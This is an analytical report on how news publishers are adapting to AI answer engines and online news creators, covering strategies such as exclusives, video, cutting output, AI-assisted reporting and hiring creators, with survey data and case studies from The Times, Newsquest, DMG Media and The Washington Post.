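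Exclusives give people a stronger reason to subscribe than to click. A hypothetical investigation that costs $15,000 would need a million visits to pay for itself at $15 in advertising per 1,000 visits. At $10 a month for a subscription, it would need 125 people who join because of it and stay for a year. Summaries elsewhere reduce visits, but they may help the newspaper find subscribers if they name it. Producing more exclusives therefore suits publishers that rely on subscriptions much better than those that rely on advertising.

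Human stories should lose fewer readers to summaries than scoops will. A summary can include the fact that a widow fought a train company for six years, but most people who read her account want more than that.

There is some evidence that publishers began to change their pages before Google launched AI Overviews. Zhao and Berman compared news sites with retail sites after ChatGPT's release and found that interactive elements on news pages grew by 68%, with no faster growth in text. They read this as a move towards content that AI can't easily copy. But advertising and targeting technology on the same pages grew by 50%, so publishers may also have been trying to earn more from each visit.

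### Is video harder to summarise?

Newman describes the case for video as a theory: chatbots easily rework text, but are more likely to link to a well-made video or podcast, which people then watch or hear as a whole. The technical part of this theory, that video and audio are harder for chatbots to rework, is already weak. Newman's report describes ChatGPT and Gemini as fully multimodal, meaning they can handle images, sound and video as well as text. It also describes how The New York Times used AI to transcribe thousands of podcasts and videos for an investigation into the movement built by the activist Charlie Kirk. The work took two weeks, whereas similar projects had taken a year or more.

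A video of a presenter reading a script is about as easy to summarise as the script. A summary is a poorer substitute for a podcast whose host the listener likes, or for footage of a flood, because people want to hear or watch the original. The safest text is also the kind people want to read in the original.

Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews link to YouTube more than to any other site. But much of YouTube isn't news, and a link doesn't mean that anyone watched the video.

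A bigger difficulty is that a publisher that moves money from articles to video will probably find most of the new audience on someone else's platform. *DNR 2026* (2026), an article for the trade site Journalism.co.uk, reports that online video networks have overtaken both television and news sites as the main source of news in the UK. Worldwide, the share of people who watch news video on publishers' own sites and apps has fallen 11 percentage points since 2021. YouTube, the platform where most publishers planned to do more, belongs to Google, so relying on it would replace one form of dependence on Google with another. The New York Times has tried to avoid the problem by adding a tab of short videos to its own app.

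### What readers could lose

The plan to cut service journalism looks the least convincing. The Times of London launched a personal finance section, Times Money, in 2025, and the paper's deputy head of digital, Anna Sbuttoni, calls it a "real subscription driver", second only to UK news. Subscribers' reading of money articles has doubled since the launch, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Times ‘fewer, better stories’ strategy leads to run of audience growth*. Publishers have good reason to drop generic guides, since a chatbot can explain how a pension works, but not to drop all practical help. Somebody about to move their savings may still want advice and calculators from a publication they trust.

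A newspaper that cuts general news can safely ignore a council meeting if readers can learn about it elsewhere. If every newspaper ignores it, readers have nowhere to learn about it and chatbots have nothing reliable to summarise. News agencies can't cut general news so easily, because other publishers pay them for broad coverage.

### Publishers that cut their output

The Times offers the most detailed example of publishing less. It cut its output from more than 200 stories a day to about 150 without reducing its staff, then had three record months for audience in early 2026. Its search traffic in February was 29% higher than a year earlier and its Discover traffic more than doubled, while most publishers were losing visits from Google.

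Editors at The Times began about two years earlier by auditing the news desk's stories. A quarter of the stories had fewer than 2,000 readers each, and many of those reported a single fact that readers could find anywhere. The Times therefore gave up little by dropping them, and reporters gained time for bigger pieces. One of these, a heavily illustrated article on the end of 142 years of coal power in Britain, became the most-read story on the site.

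The cuts may not have caused the growth. The Times also moved to a .com address in 2024, did a lot of technical SEO work and changed when it published stories. It had tried something similar before generative AI. Digiday reported that after the paper cut the number of home news stories, app readers spent 25% longer in that section. This suggests that the strategy is sound, but not that it is a specific defence against AI. Mediabistro's *The Times cut output and grew* argues that it works for publishers with an established subscriber base and institutional backing, which most local newspapers lack.

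Hearst UK, which owns Good Housekeeping and Cosmopolitan, has made its journalists enter a reason for every article in a spreadsheet before they pitch it. The options include search, Discover, newsletters and members. Many who thought they were writing for search were getting their readers from Discover, where different headlines work. Between 20% and 70% of articles, depending on the brand or section, got fewer than 1,000 page views, according to *Hearst starts with ‘why’ as journalists asked to produce fewer articles* (Tobitt, 2026).

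Hearst's audience director, Malcolm Coles, said traffic rose as the number of articles fell. Good Housekeeping's British audience nearly doubled in the year to July 2025, but in May 2026 it was 1.4% smaller than a year earlier. Coles attributes the later decline to journalists spending more time on newsletters and Apple News, and says total output is probably unchanged. If so, Hearst has moved work away from the open web more than it has reduced output.

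Both companies described their own successes, and a publisher that lost readers after cutting a quarter of its stories would be less likely to talk about it. Still, their experience shows that a publisher can cut many articles without an obvious loss of audience.

### More stories at lower cost

Newsquest, a large British publisher of local newspapers, has instead increased its output. Over three years, it went from about 45,000 stories a month to about 65,000, while its number of journalists grew by about 5% (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Traffic is rented, relationships are the freehold*). That is about 38% more stories per journalist (65 ÷ 45 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.38).

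Newsquest gives much of the routine work to "AI-assisted reporters". According to AOP's *The AI-Assisted Reporter*, a reporter enters a press release or planning application as notes, the AI drafts a story from them, and the reporter corrects the draft. Newsquest had seven of these reporters at the end of 2023 and later employed 36, according to Maher's *Newsquest now employing 36 ‘AI-assisted reporters’*.

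AOP says a team of just over 30 produces 9,000 stories a month, or roughly 14 per person each working day. Newman reports that the software can draft up to 30 a day for each reporter. At that rate, a reporter on an eight-hour shift has 16 minutes per story, which is enough to check names and quotations against a press release but not to check whether the release is true.

This approach works financially because a cheap story needs few readers to cover its cost. Suppose a reporter costs $200 a day and each story earns $15 per 1,000 visits. If the reporter writes three stories a day, each needs about 4,400 visits to break even, compared with about 950 if the reporter writes 14. If search visits fall sharply, the cheaper story is more likely to still cover its cost, even though an AI answer could easily replace it.

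Newsquest's chief executive, Henry Faure Walker, says the saved time goes into community reporting. Press Gazette reported his example of the Hexham Courant, where the AI-assisted reporter filled most of the paper for a week while a colleague investigated after vandals cut down the Sycamore Gap tree in 2023. The growth in output doesn't show how often this happens, or how many people read the extra 20,000 stories.

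Velora Cycling takes automation further. Peter Stuart, a former editor of Cycling News, launched it in late 2025 as a one-person newsroom. AI drafts its articles, picks images, writes social media posts and helps to check facts, while Stuart oversees the work and adds commentary. Ulrike Langer, who writes a newsletter about AI in the media, says that by June 2026 the site had become a showcase for what its system could do for other publishers. Selling the system may be a better business than cycling news, and that prospect gives Stuart a reason to present the experiment as a success.

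Other companies are trying similar approaches. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that Cleveland.com hired an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' notes into articles with a chatbot and check the results, so that reporters could spend more time gathering news. Press Gazette's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out first-line news reporting* describes a plan in which separate agents choose stories, write them, find pictures, and check facts and legal risks, with a human at the end of the process.

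Producing news cheaply can also make it less distinctive. According to CJR, reporters at McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, objected when the company began using their articles to publish AI-made summaries and lists, which sometimes got details slightly wrong. Publishers make much the same complaint about Google. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) used three AI detectors on opinion articles and found that AI-modified text had grown most at local and college outlets. AI made the writing more readable but reduced the density of names, such as those of people and places. If local news changes in the same way, it will lose some of its local detail.

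Newman predicts a "barbell effect", with distinctive human journalism at one end, automated output at the other, and falling audiences and income for publishers in between. The Leeds newspaper might be in the middle if it still paid reporters to write stories that anyone could copy, but couldn't afford many investigations. But the prediction applies better to types of story than to companies. Newsquest and Cleveland.com are trying to automate routine writing to pay for original reporting, so a regional publisher doesn't have to choose one end.

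### AI and newsroom jobs

In the survey, 44% of media leaders called the results of AI in their own newsrooms promising, 42% limited and 13% transformational. Almost all (97%) considered AI important for back-end tasks such as transcription and copyediting.

Narrow tools seem to have produced the clearest gains. At the Reuters news agency, 150 journalists use software that pulls key facts from press releases for them to verify, and it has halved the average time to send certain alerts. The Norwegian local paper iTromsø has found scoops with a tool that searches government documents. By contrast, The Washington Post launched AI-generated podcasts even though internal tests had found invented interpretations and misattributed quotations. An engineer interviewed for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) said a chatbot's mistakes had probably made debugging take longer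 than it would have without the chatbot.

Of the media leaders, 67% said AI had not allowed them to cut any jobs, 16% reported a small reduction in staff or freelancers, and 9% had added roles. Later evidence is mostly consistent with this, showing that automation had not led to large cuts. Newsquest employs more journalists than before, and The Times kept its numbers level. Zhao and Berman found that editorial roles made up a growing share of publishers' job advertisements, although that share can rise just because publishers advertise fewer other jobs.

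The cuts at Business Insider suggest that falling traffic has been a greater threat to jobs so far. But averages can hide losses in particular roles. Another engineer in the 2026 interviews said their company had fired some proofreaders because of an in-house version of ChatGPT, and that the decision "was not very popular".

Editors who keep their jobs may have more text to check. In August 2026, twenty media managers described in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* how they were redesigning their workflows as human oversight came under pressure. Readers often can't tell how much checking took place. AUT's *AI-assisted news common in NZ* (2026) reports that New Zealand newsrooms commonly use AI without disclosing every use. Its researcher, Merja Myllylahti, warns that this can erode trust. Losing trust would especially hurt publishers who hope it will lead people to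 choose them over a chatbot.

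## How creators compete with news organisations

Original reporting may give people a reason to choose a newspaper over a chatbot, but newspapers also compete with creators. In Newman's survey, 70% of media leaders worried about losing audience attention to creators, and 39% worried about losing staff who might do better on their own.

### How a feed finds viewers for a stranger

Social networks used to show people mainly what the accounts they followed had posted, so a newspaper with 200,000 followers could expect to reach far more people than someone with 200. TikTok's main feed instead shows people posts that its software predicts will interest them, and Instagram, Facebook and YouTube now rank much of what they recommend in a similar way.

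Suppose a train driver in Leeds with 200 followers films a one-minute video about why her colleagues are striking. The platform shows it to 500 people who have watched videos about trains or Leeds, and records how they react. It then uses the results to score the video for similar people. A much simplified score, with made-up weights, might be:

score = proportion who finish the video + 5 × proportion who share it

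The driver's video scores 0.80 if 60% of viewers finish it and 4% share it, while the newspaper's video about the strike scores 0.35 if 30% finish it and 1% share it. The platform then shows the driver's video to many more people, although the newspaper has a thousand times as many followers. Real systems use far more signals. A platform can also change the weights at any time, so a creator's audience isn't secure either.

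Survey evidence fits this account. According to Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet*, 69% of Americans who regularly get news from influencers mostly happen to come across it, while 31% mostly seek it out.

Platforms also have a financial reason to favour video. A link to an article takes the user to another site, where the platform can't show its own ads, whereas a video plays inside the feed and another follows it. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 77% of people watch online news video each week. Only 23% watch it on news organisations' own sites and apps, down five percentage points in a year. Nielsen (2026) notes in *2026 Digital News Report out* that all of the growth is on other companies' platforms. Some of the videos on those platforms come from news organisations, but the survey can't show how many.

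### What it costs, and who pays

A creator can film, edit and publish with a phone. Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping News Creators and Influencers in Social and Video Networks* that political commentary is especially cheap to produce because it needs no newsgathering. Online commentators also don't have to follow the impartiality rules that apply to broadcasters in some countries.

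Creators on YouTube and TikTok mostly earn money from sponsorships, paid promotions and a share of advertising revenue. Writers are more likely to sell subscriptions through newsletter services such as Substack and Beehiiv. At a hypothetical rate of $3 per 1,000 views, a creator would need 20 million views a year, or about 385,000 a week, to earn $60,000. A newsletter writer could earn the same from 500 people paying $10 a month, before the newsletter service takes its fee.

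Most creators get far fewer than 385,000 views a week. Newman and colleagues report that even the top news creators in smaller countries typically get tens of thousands of plays per video. At the same rate of $3 per 1,000 plays, 50,000 would earn $150.

The subscription figures help explain why editors worry about losing staff. A football or courts reporter with a few hundred devoted readers may be able to take many of them along when they leave. Newman and colleagues found many former journalists among specialist creators. But leaving means giving up a salary, and Egan, in *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?*, expects many creators to drop out because they can't keep up the output or build a viable business. Most of the news influencers sampled in a 2024 Pew study (77%) had no current or past link to a news organisation.

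### How many people get news from creators

Estimates for the United States alone range from 21% to 57%, mainly because surveys ask different questions. The 57% figure comes from a Media Insight Project survey, which Media Confidential's *More Americans Getting Some News From Independent Creators* (2026) summarises.

| Survey | People surveyed | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital News Report 2026 | 97,520 people in 48 markets | News-focused creators, in the past week | 27% |
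| Digital News Report 2026 | The same people | Creators of any type, in the past week | 46% |
| Pew, August 2025 | US adults | "Regularly" getting news from news influencers | 21% |
| Media Insight Project, spring 2026 | US teenagers and adults | At least some news from influencers or independent creators | 57% |

Pew counts only influencers who have a large following and often post about news or political or social issues. Someone who occasionally hears a gaming streamer talk about an election could be included in the 46% or the 57%, but not in Pew's 21%. The 27% is the most useful figure for publishers because it covers creators who mainly deal with news, though it includes people who watched only one video in a week.

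Age makes a large difference in every survey. Pew found that 38% of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly get news from influencers, compared with 23% of those 30 to 49, 16% of those 50 to 64, and 8% of those 65 and older. In the Media Insight Project survey, 81% of teenagers got at least some news from creators. Matsa (2026) reports in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* that the share of adults under 30 who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 9% in 2020 to 39%, although some of that news comes from publishers' accounts.

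Newman and colleagues found that, among people who use social media for news, 48% of those under 35 paid most attention to creators and 41% to traditional media, compared with 35% and 44% of older people. Respondents could choose both, and the question was about a single social network that they used, so the answers leave out news they read elsewhere.

The Digital News Report also asked how far news-focused creators met people's needs. Worldwide, 47% of those who used such creators said that they met most or all of their needs, which is 13% of everyone surveyed (0.27 × 0.47 ≈ 0.13). Only 3% said that creators met all of their needs. The national figures vary enormously:

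| Country | Creators meet most or all news needs |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 34% |
| Kenya | 33% |
| Thailand | 26% |
| Peru | 23% |
| Mexico | 19% |
| United States | 15% |
| Hungary | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 6% |
| Netherlands | 2% |

The Nigerian and Kenyan samples contain too many young, urban English speakers, so the national figures are probably lower. Age matters too, since about three-quarters of Kenyans are under 35, compared with about a quarter of people in Japan. Reliance on creators is also higher where more people use social media as their main source of news.

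Politics also explains some of creators' popularity. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) found that the best-known creators in the United States, Brazil and Poland tend to be partisan commentators. In Turkey, where the government controls most of the national media, the five most frequently named creators all criticise it, and many of the people Turks regard as news creators are journalists who can no longer work freely in mainstream media. They are filling a gap that the state created rather than taking readers away from healthy newspapers.

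In Denmark, Norway, Germany and Sweden, many of the "creators" people named were presenters or journalists at traditional media companies. News organisations therefore already have part of the audience for creators.

### Why Newman puts creators and AI together

Newman describes AI answer engines and human creators as "twin threats". Both weaken readers' connection to news organisations, because creators draw attention towards individuals and AI systems provide information in answers instead of articles. The commuter in Leeds might learn about the strike from the driver's video, ask a chatbot how to get a refund, and never open the newspaper. A commuter who does this every week never gets into the habit of visiting the newspaper's site.

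A newspaper can respond to creators by putting its own journalists on camera. People who like watching a person explain the news might also like watching the paper's transport reporter. But this does little to bring back readers of a guide to claiming a refund once an AI answer has given them the steps.

The evidence on creators is also weaker than the evidence on AI summaries. Randomised experiments have measured how many clicks websites lose to AI summaries, while the research on creators relies on surveys, which can show who watches them but not what those people would have read otherwise.

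AI can also help creators compete with news organisations. Tools that transcribe interviews, write captions and translate scripts let one person do work that used to take several, which helps a lone creator more than a newspaper that already employs people to do it. AI summaries also link to many YouTube videos, and Google Discover may be shifting towards video too. The Reuters Institute quotes a report that Discover traffic to the sites of Reach, a British newspaper publisher, was down 46% in the second half of the year. Reach's chief executive told investors that the platform was prioritising user-generated content and video. That is the company's own explanation, and a change in ranking could have hurt Reach for other reasons too.

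Chatbots could take viewers from creators as well. A creator who explains a complicated strike in simple terms offers much the same service as a chatbot, and the chatbot can answer follow-up questions. For now, though, people who use chatbots for news are more open than others to individual journalists and influencers, so the same people may be adopting both.

Newman and colleagues describe creators who explain the news as "essentially remixing mainstream content". That also fairly describes what chatbots do with the news, and both depend on reporting.

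### Are creators direct competitors?

Newman's own report says that most news creators don't compete directly with news organisations, and that much of what they produce is opinion. Newman and colleagues sorted creators into four types, which compete with publishers in quite different ways:

| Type of creator | Closest equivalent at a news organisation | Strength of the competition |
|---|---|---|
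| Commentary | Columnists and talk shows | Strong in the US, Brazil and India, weaker where broadcasters use social media well |
| News and investigation | Reporters | Weakest overall, because few creators can afford large-scale newsgathering |
| Explanation | Explainers and background articles | Strong among young people, but it relies on others' reporting |
| Specialism | Specialist reporters | Mainly a problem of losing staff and their most loyal readers |

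Survey respondents named commentators more often than any other type of creator. This finding is based on about 40,000 different names that respondents typed in, and it may exaggerate the importance of famous hosts, because people may watch dozens of explainers in a feed without remembering who made them.

The media leaders plan to publish more opinion, analysis and explanation, which puts them in competition with creators where creators are strongest. Their plan to do more original reporting exposes them less to that competition.

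Egan, lead author of the Digital News Report 2026, argues that people mostly use creators in addition to traditional news. Among people who use news-focused creators, 60% also get online news from outside social media and video networks, compared with 51% of everyone surveyed. The 51% includes the creators' audience, which is 27% of the sample, so the figure for everyone else works out at about 48%. In the UK, the Guardian's website reaches 25% of people who use news creators, compared with 15% of the whole sample. For Sky News, the figures are 19% and 13%.

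These figures rule out the idea that most people who watch creators have abandoned newspapers, but they don't show whether creators have reduced newspaper reading. People who are keen on news use more of every source, so those who watch creators might have read even more newspaper articles if creators didn't exist. Weekly reach also doesn't detect people reading less often. The survey still counts someone who used to visit the Guardian every day and now visits only on Sundays.

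Changes over time suggest that creators aren't the main reason publishers are losing visits. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who regularly get news from influencers was 21% in both 2024 and 2025, so a surge in the number of people following creators can't explain the steep fall in search visits to American news sites during 2025, although the same people could have spent more time watching. Worldwide, the use of news sites and apps has fallen 12 percentage points since 2020, while the use of social media and video networks for news has been largely stable. Many people seem to have cut back on news. Since 2021, the share who are very or extremely interested in it has dropped from 59% to just under 46%.

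Creators may matter more for readers newspapers have never had. Among 18- to 24-year-olds who hadn't read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one regularly. In France, HugoDécrypte, a young creator who explains the news in short videos, reaches 28% of people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper Le Figaro. French 18- to 24-year-olds also consider creators more knowledgeable and trustworthy than mainstream media. A newspaper might lose no subscribers to HugoDécrypte this year but still find in ten years that few people in their thirties have ever considered subscribing.

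Creators already compete directly with news organisations for some of readers' money. Among people who pay for online news, 21% in the United States and 29% in Canada pay individuals. They can pay for a newspaper too, but someone who already spends $10 a month on a writer's newsletter may be less willing to spend another $10 on the local paper.

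## How newsrooms turn journalists into creators

In Newman's survey, 76% of media leaders said they would try to get their staff to behave more like creators in 2026. Half planned to partner with creators, 31% planned to hire them, and 28% planned to set up creator studios or joint ventures. The first two shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of leaders must have planned both to get their staff to act more like creators and to partner with creators.

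The order probably reflects how easy each option is. An editor can simply ask a reporter to film a video, but a joint venture needs money, lawyers and a willing creator. The 76% could therefore include both companies that held one training day and companies that rebuilt their newsrooms around video.

### What behaving like a creator involves

Suppose a Leeds newspaper's transport reporter covers a union meeting. In the past she would only have written a 600-word article. Now she also films herself on her phone outside the station, explaining why the drivers are striking. She shows viewers the pay offer and tells them how she got it. She then spends half an hour answering comments, and one of the questions becomes her next story. If she posts from an account in her own name, some viewers will follow her but not the newspaper.

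In *POV*, Kaja Godart (2026), a German journalist who founded an online magazine, describes doing this work herself. She gained almost 50,000 Instagram followers within a few months, though she would have preferred to stay in the background. Instead of headlines, she now writes "hooks", opening lines meant to stop people scrolling. She also chooses music, writes captions and replies to comments.

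Some reporters are bad at making videos, at least without help. Jason Koebler recalls in 404 Media's *At Least We Know the Washington Post Isn't Buying Views* that an editor at U.S. News & World Report had the newsroom make YouTube videos in 2012. Koebler had no training, spoke in a monotone and blinked constantly, and many of the videos got only several dozen views.

### Ownership, editing and money

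The four plans lead to different working arrangements. Contracts vary, but the usual patterns are roughly these:

| Model | Whose account | Who has the final edit | How the creator earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | The publisher's, sometimes alongside a personal one | The publisher | Salary |
| Hired creators | The publisher's | The publisher | Salary |
| Partnership | The creator's or the publisher's | Depends on the contract | A fee or a share of revenue |
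| Studio or joint venture | Often the joint business's | Depends on the contract | A share of profits, sometimes with a fee |

Whether a newspaper pays a creator a fee or a share of revenue can greatly affect what each side earns. In a hypothetical deal, the Leeds newspaper could pay a football creator $25,000 for a series or split the revenue equally. If the series earns $10,000, the newspaper loses $15,000 with the fee, while the split gives each side $5,000. If it earns $100,000, the newspaper keeps $75,000 after paying the fee but only $50,000 under the split. These figures exclude production costs. A creator who is confident of a large audience should therefore want a share, but the newspaper would most want to pay that creator a fee.

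### Reporters in front of the camera

Publishers such as Wired and The New York Times rely mainly on their own staff. Their reporters appear in videos to explain stories they have worked on. The publisher controls the account and the final edit, and the reporter brings knowledge that an outside presenter would have to learn.

The Times has regarded journalists' personal projects as a distraction from reporting, according to Nieman Lab (2025). Neither company has reported the effect of its on-camera reporters separately from the rest of its work, so it's unclear whether those reporters brought in subscribers.

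### Creators on the payroll

DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, has the best-documented project. It launched creator-led social channels in October 2025 and had hired more than two dozen creators about six months later, according to Digiday's *Inside The Daily Mail's creator-led content playbook*. Some already had a following, such as Prashan Leigh, who interviews people in the street and had nearly 20,000 followers on TikTok. Mimi Yates, who has a background in journalism, got her job after an internship and a screen test.

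They publish on Mail-branded accounts and pitch ideas to the company's editors at a meeting every morning. DMG tries each new format seven to ten times, making adjustments along the way, and aims for at least the channel's average number of views.

DMG said the creators' videos averaged 250,000 to 300,000 views, more than its traditional channels. But its main Daily Mail account averaged about 250,000, so the creators' videos got only about 0–20% more views than that account's. The creators were making 10 to 20 videos a day, which at those averages would bring 75 to 180 million views a month, or 1–3% of the 6 to 7 billion that DMG reports across all its social accounts.

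The company hasn't disclosed what the project earns. About 100 people worked in the teams behind it, and 25 to 30 of them made original content. At a hypothetical $3 per 1,000 views, the videos would earn $225,000 to $540,000 a month, or $2,250 to $5,400 per team member. Sponsors are therefore important, and one of them, the British financial company Nationwide, helped launch a personal finance channel that gained 200,000 followers in four or five months.

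Abigail Niziankiewicz, who buys advertising for clients at the agency Mediassociates, called the project a smart way to diversify but "fundamentally different" from working with independent creators, who bring their own devoted audiences. DMG has to build audiences for most of its hires, and an advertiser can easily go to an established creator instead.

CNN Creators has been slower to take shape. NewscastStudio's *CNN launching ‘Creators’ initiative for digital native storytelling* (2025) described a plan for a team of young presenters, starting with an introductory show on CNN International on 23 October 2025. A permanent format and a purpose-built studio in Doha were to follow in early 2026, but the network did not unveil the studio until mid-September (CNN, 2026). It was still hiring in November, when the producer Yahya Salem joined the team in Doha (CNN, 2026). The project has continued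 past its first year, but CNN has not reported audience or income figures for it.

In the Netherlands, the publisher Mediahuis launched SPIL, later renamed SPILNEWS, in June 2025. Mediahuis's *New journalism player SPIL tackles news poverty among young people* describes a core team of an experienced editor-in-chief and four journalists in their twenties, who also present the videos. Outside creators contribute as correspondents on subjects such as money, law and health. SPIL makes editorial and business decisions independently of Mediahuis's newspapers and aims to support itself by 2027.

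Its following is still small. Mediahuis' *SPILNEWS* lists 17,852 followers on TikTok, 7,194 on Instagram and 1,050 on YouTube, and 12.5 million views across the three over an unstated period. Those 26,000 or so followers could hardly have produced that many views alone, so most must have come from people who found it through the platforms' recommendations. At the same hypothetical $3 per 1,000 views, they would have earned $37,500, or $7,500 for each of the five people. The project will probably struggle to support itself by 2027 without sponsors or continued help from Mediahuis.

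On 12 May 2026, SPILNEWS launched Hotline, a series in which five young creators give their opinions on social issues, according to Retriever's *SPILNEWS gives young people a voice with new video series Hotline*.

Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, started from a much stronger position with ABC News Loop, a service of explainers made for social media. *Coming to your feed* reports that ABC News already had 1.2 million followers on TikTok and 1.3 million on Instagram when it announced Loop, which was due to launch in 2026. There are no reported results for Loop, and ABC News's follower counts don't measure how well the new service performs.

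### Partnerships

The Independent has a partnership with Adam Clery, who explains football tactics on the YouTube channel ACFC. Broadcast's *Karel Prince, aka The HMRC of Football and Adam Clery* (2026) reports that the channel had more than 225,000 subscribers that year and describes it as "backed by" the Independent. This could mean anything from sponsorship to part-ownership, and neither side has disclosed how they split the money.

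In addition to Clery's videos, The Independent has an email newsletter under his name, launched in October 2025 (The Independent, *The Adam Clery Football Column*, 2025). People who discover Clery on YouTube can sign up, which lets the publisher reach them without relying on YouTube's recommendations.

The company is putting more into this approach. On 30 November 2026 it appointed Georgia Brown as chief executive of Independent Studio, its creator-led video and podcast business, according to Podnews' *Independent Media appoints Georgia Brown as CEO of Independent Studio* (2026). The announcement calls the studio a key pillar of future growth. The company probably would not have appointed a separate chief executive for a business it considered a failure, though a profit figure would be stronger evidence of success.

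Vox Media built much of its podcast business around well-known hosts such as Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway. It still had to start selling parts of the company, which it blamed on lost search traffic, but it has not reported separate results for its partnerships with the hosts.

The Washington Post planned to partner with outside writers through a project called Ripple, which would publish opinion pieces from other newspapers, popular Substack writers and eventually amateurs, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Planning to Bring in ‘Nonprofessional Writers’*. An AI writing coach called Ember would help the amateurs. The pieces would appear on the Post's website and app, but outside its paywall and separate from its own opinion section. This would let the Post publish many more columns without hiring many more columnists. No audience or income figures have been reported for Ripple for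 2026, the year the Post laid off a third of its newsroom.

The Guardian's American operation has also begun working with writers who bring their own followings, according to Editor and Publisher's *The Guardian turns to writer partnerships to build direct reader relationships* (2026). It is too early to know the results.

Publishers that waited may find partnerships with creators expensive. Smith Galer (2026), in *Creator collaborations will price out most of news media*, argues that the top creators now have their own teams, so presenter fees and one-off videos will attract only people with smaller audiences. Even they may refuse if they can earn as much from their own channels and keep all the rights. Smith Galer runs a social media consultancy and benefits if newsrooms spend more on such work, but her argument follows from the difference between paying creators a fee and giving them a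 share of the proceeds.

Mercante (2026), in *Creators say it's difficult to make money from news*, reports that news creators are struggling to build sustainable businesses under platforms' rules and advertisers' guidelines. A few creators are too expensive for most newspapers, but many others would probably welcome a regular fee. A regional newspaper might do better with someone whom 10,000 people in Leeds watch every week than with a star who has two million followers.

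### Dave Jorgenson and The Washington Post

Publishers that make a journalist famous risk losing both the journalist and part of the audience. Dave Jorgenson, the clearest example, joined The Washington Post in 2017, launched its TikTok account in 2019 and became known as the paper's "TikTok guy". Over six years, videos under the name Washington Post Universe received more than a billion views, according to Status.

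The Post owned that account, but it also helped Jorgenson build one of his own. In early 2025, the paper let him publish Local News International, a series it had produced, on his personal YouTube channel, Nieman Lab reported. He left in July 2025 and gave the series' name to the company he founded with Micah Gelman and Lauren Saks, his former bosses in the Post's video department.

*How Dave Jorgenson took the Washington Post video audience with him* (Brooker, 2026) cites research by Matt Karolian showing that monthly views of the Washington Post Universe channel on YouTube fell 85%, from 54 million in April 2025 to 8.2 million in September. But April was the channel's peak, three months before Jorgenson left, so some of the fall may have come before then.

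By January 2026, Local News International had more views than the Post's main YouTube channel, which published ten times as many videos:

| January 2026 | Videos | Average views | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local News International, YouTube | 14 | 1.5 million | 22.4 million |
| The Washington Post, YouTube | 139 | 148,000 | 20.7 million |
| Washington Post Universe, YouTube | 9 | 355,000 | 3.2 million |
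| Local News International, TikTok | 13 | 169,000 | 2.2 million |
| Washington Post Universe, TikTok | 8 | 242,000 | 1.9 million |

These are Press Gazette's counts, as Brooker gives them. The Post's two YouTube channels together still had slightly more views (23.9 million) than Jorgenson's company, and its average TikTok video also did better than his. So an established account keeps some of its value after the presenter leaves, although the Post was getting far fewer views per YouTube video than Jorgenson.

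He did not take the whole audience either. Local News International and Washington Post Universe together had 25.6 million YouTube views in January, less than half of what Universe alone had in its best month, so some viewers probably watched neither.

Jorgenson's company grew from 258,000 YouTube subscribers in February 2026 to more than 425,000 in August and was profitable by then, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Defusing Misinformation Through Humor* (2026). Saks and Gelman also advise other newsrooms on video for a fee, and the company has a grant from MediaWise to launch a network of teenage creators. The profit therefore doesn't prove that advertising on short news videos can support three experienced journalists.

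Money was only part of why he left. He told Brooker that video wasn't getting the support it needed at the Post. He told Columbia Journalism Review that newspapers often promote people who do good work to editor or manager so they can pay them more, but that he wanted to keep making videos. A publisher could avoid this second problem by creating a senior, well-paid job for presenters who don't want to manage anyone.

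By May 2026, the Post had stopped posting original video on TikTok and was resharing footage from news agencies, according to The Present Age's *Nobody Asked for This Washington Post Podcast*. It had also spent $80,000 on audio and video equipment for a new podcast by its editorial board. Koebler compared the podcast's popularity to that of those 2012 videos; the Post evidently had money for equipment but lacked people viewers wanted to watch.

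DMG keeps its creators on Mail-branded accounts, so it would nominally keep the followers if Yates or Leigh left, just as the Post kept its own. Kerstin Hasse of the International News Media Association, a publishers' body, told Digiday that publishers who hire creators will need a plan for retaining them.

But one success is weak evidence of how often journalists can do this. Jorgenson had six years of paid practice at the Post, an unusual talent for comedy and two experienced partners. He thanks the Post for the chance to experiment. Journalists who leave and fail get much less coverage, so editors shouldn't assume that every popular reporter could take an audience with them.

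### Impartiality and advertising

Reporters who talk to viewers as friends will eventually be asked for their opinions. If a viewer asks a Leeds transport reporter whether she supports a strike, she may seem evasive if she refuses to answer, but she may lose the trust of half her sources if she does. Creators who give their opinions don't have this problem, which makes them an awkward model for a newspaper that promises impartial news.

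Jorgenson replies that a journalist can borrow the style without giving up the standards. He says his team checks its facts and corrects its mistakes, and he calls himself an independent journalist so that viewers can tell him from people who only repackage the news. Clery told an industry audience that viewers are turning towards more authentic material that doesn't set out to make them angry, which offers some encouragement to editors who fear that platforms reward only outrage. However, this is one successful creator's impression, and his subject, football tactics, is easier to discuss calmly than immigration.

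Working for a publisher can help creators maintain standards, because it gives them an editor and a code of conduct. Independent creators mostly have to write their own rules, and Columbia Journalism Review's *In creators we trust* (2026) asks what they would gain from adopting a code of ethics. Hasse sees hiring creators as an answer to the old fear that publishers must compromise their journalism to reach people on social media.

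Advertising is a more concrete problem than opinion. Yates makes daily news videos and a series on subjects such as homeless people who have jobs. She also fronted a Daily Mail advertising campaign for the clothing chain Primark that imitated a news report, and one video got 1.3 million views. If Yates later investigated conditions at a clothing company, viewers could reasonably question her independence, even if her reporting was honest. Newspapers traditionally kept advertising staff and reporters apart to prevent this. SPILNEWS says its editors oversee every brand partnership, which should prevent the worst mistakes, but those editors also know that the project is supposed to pay for itself by 2027.

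### Work, pay and privacy

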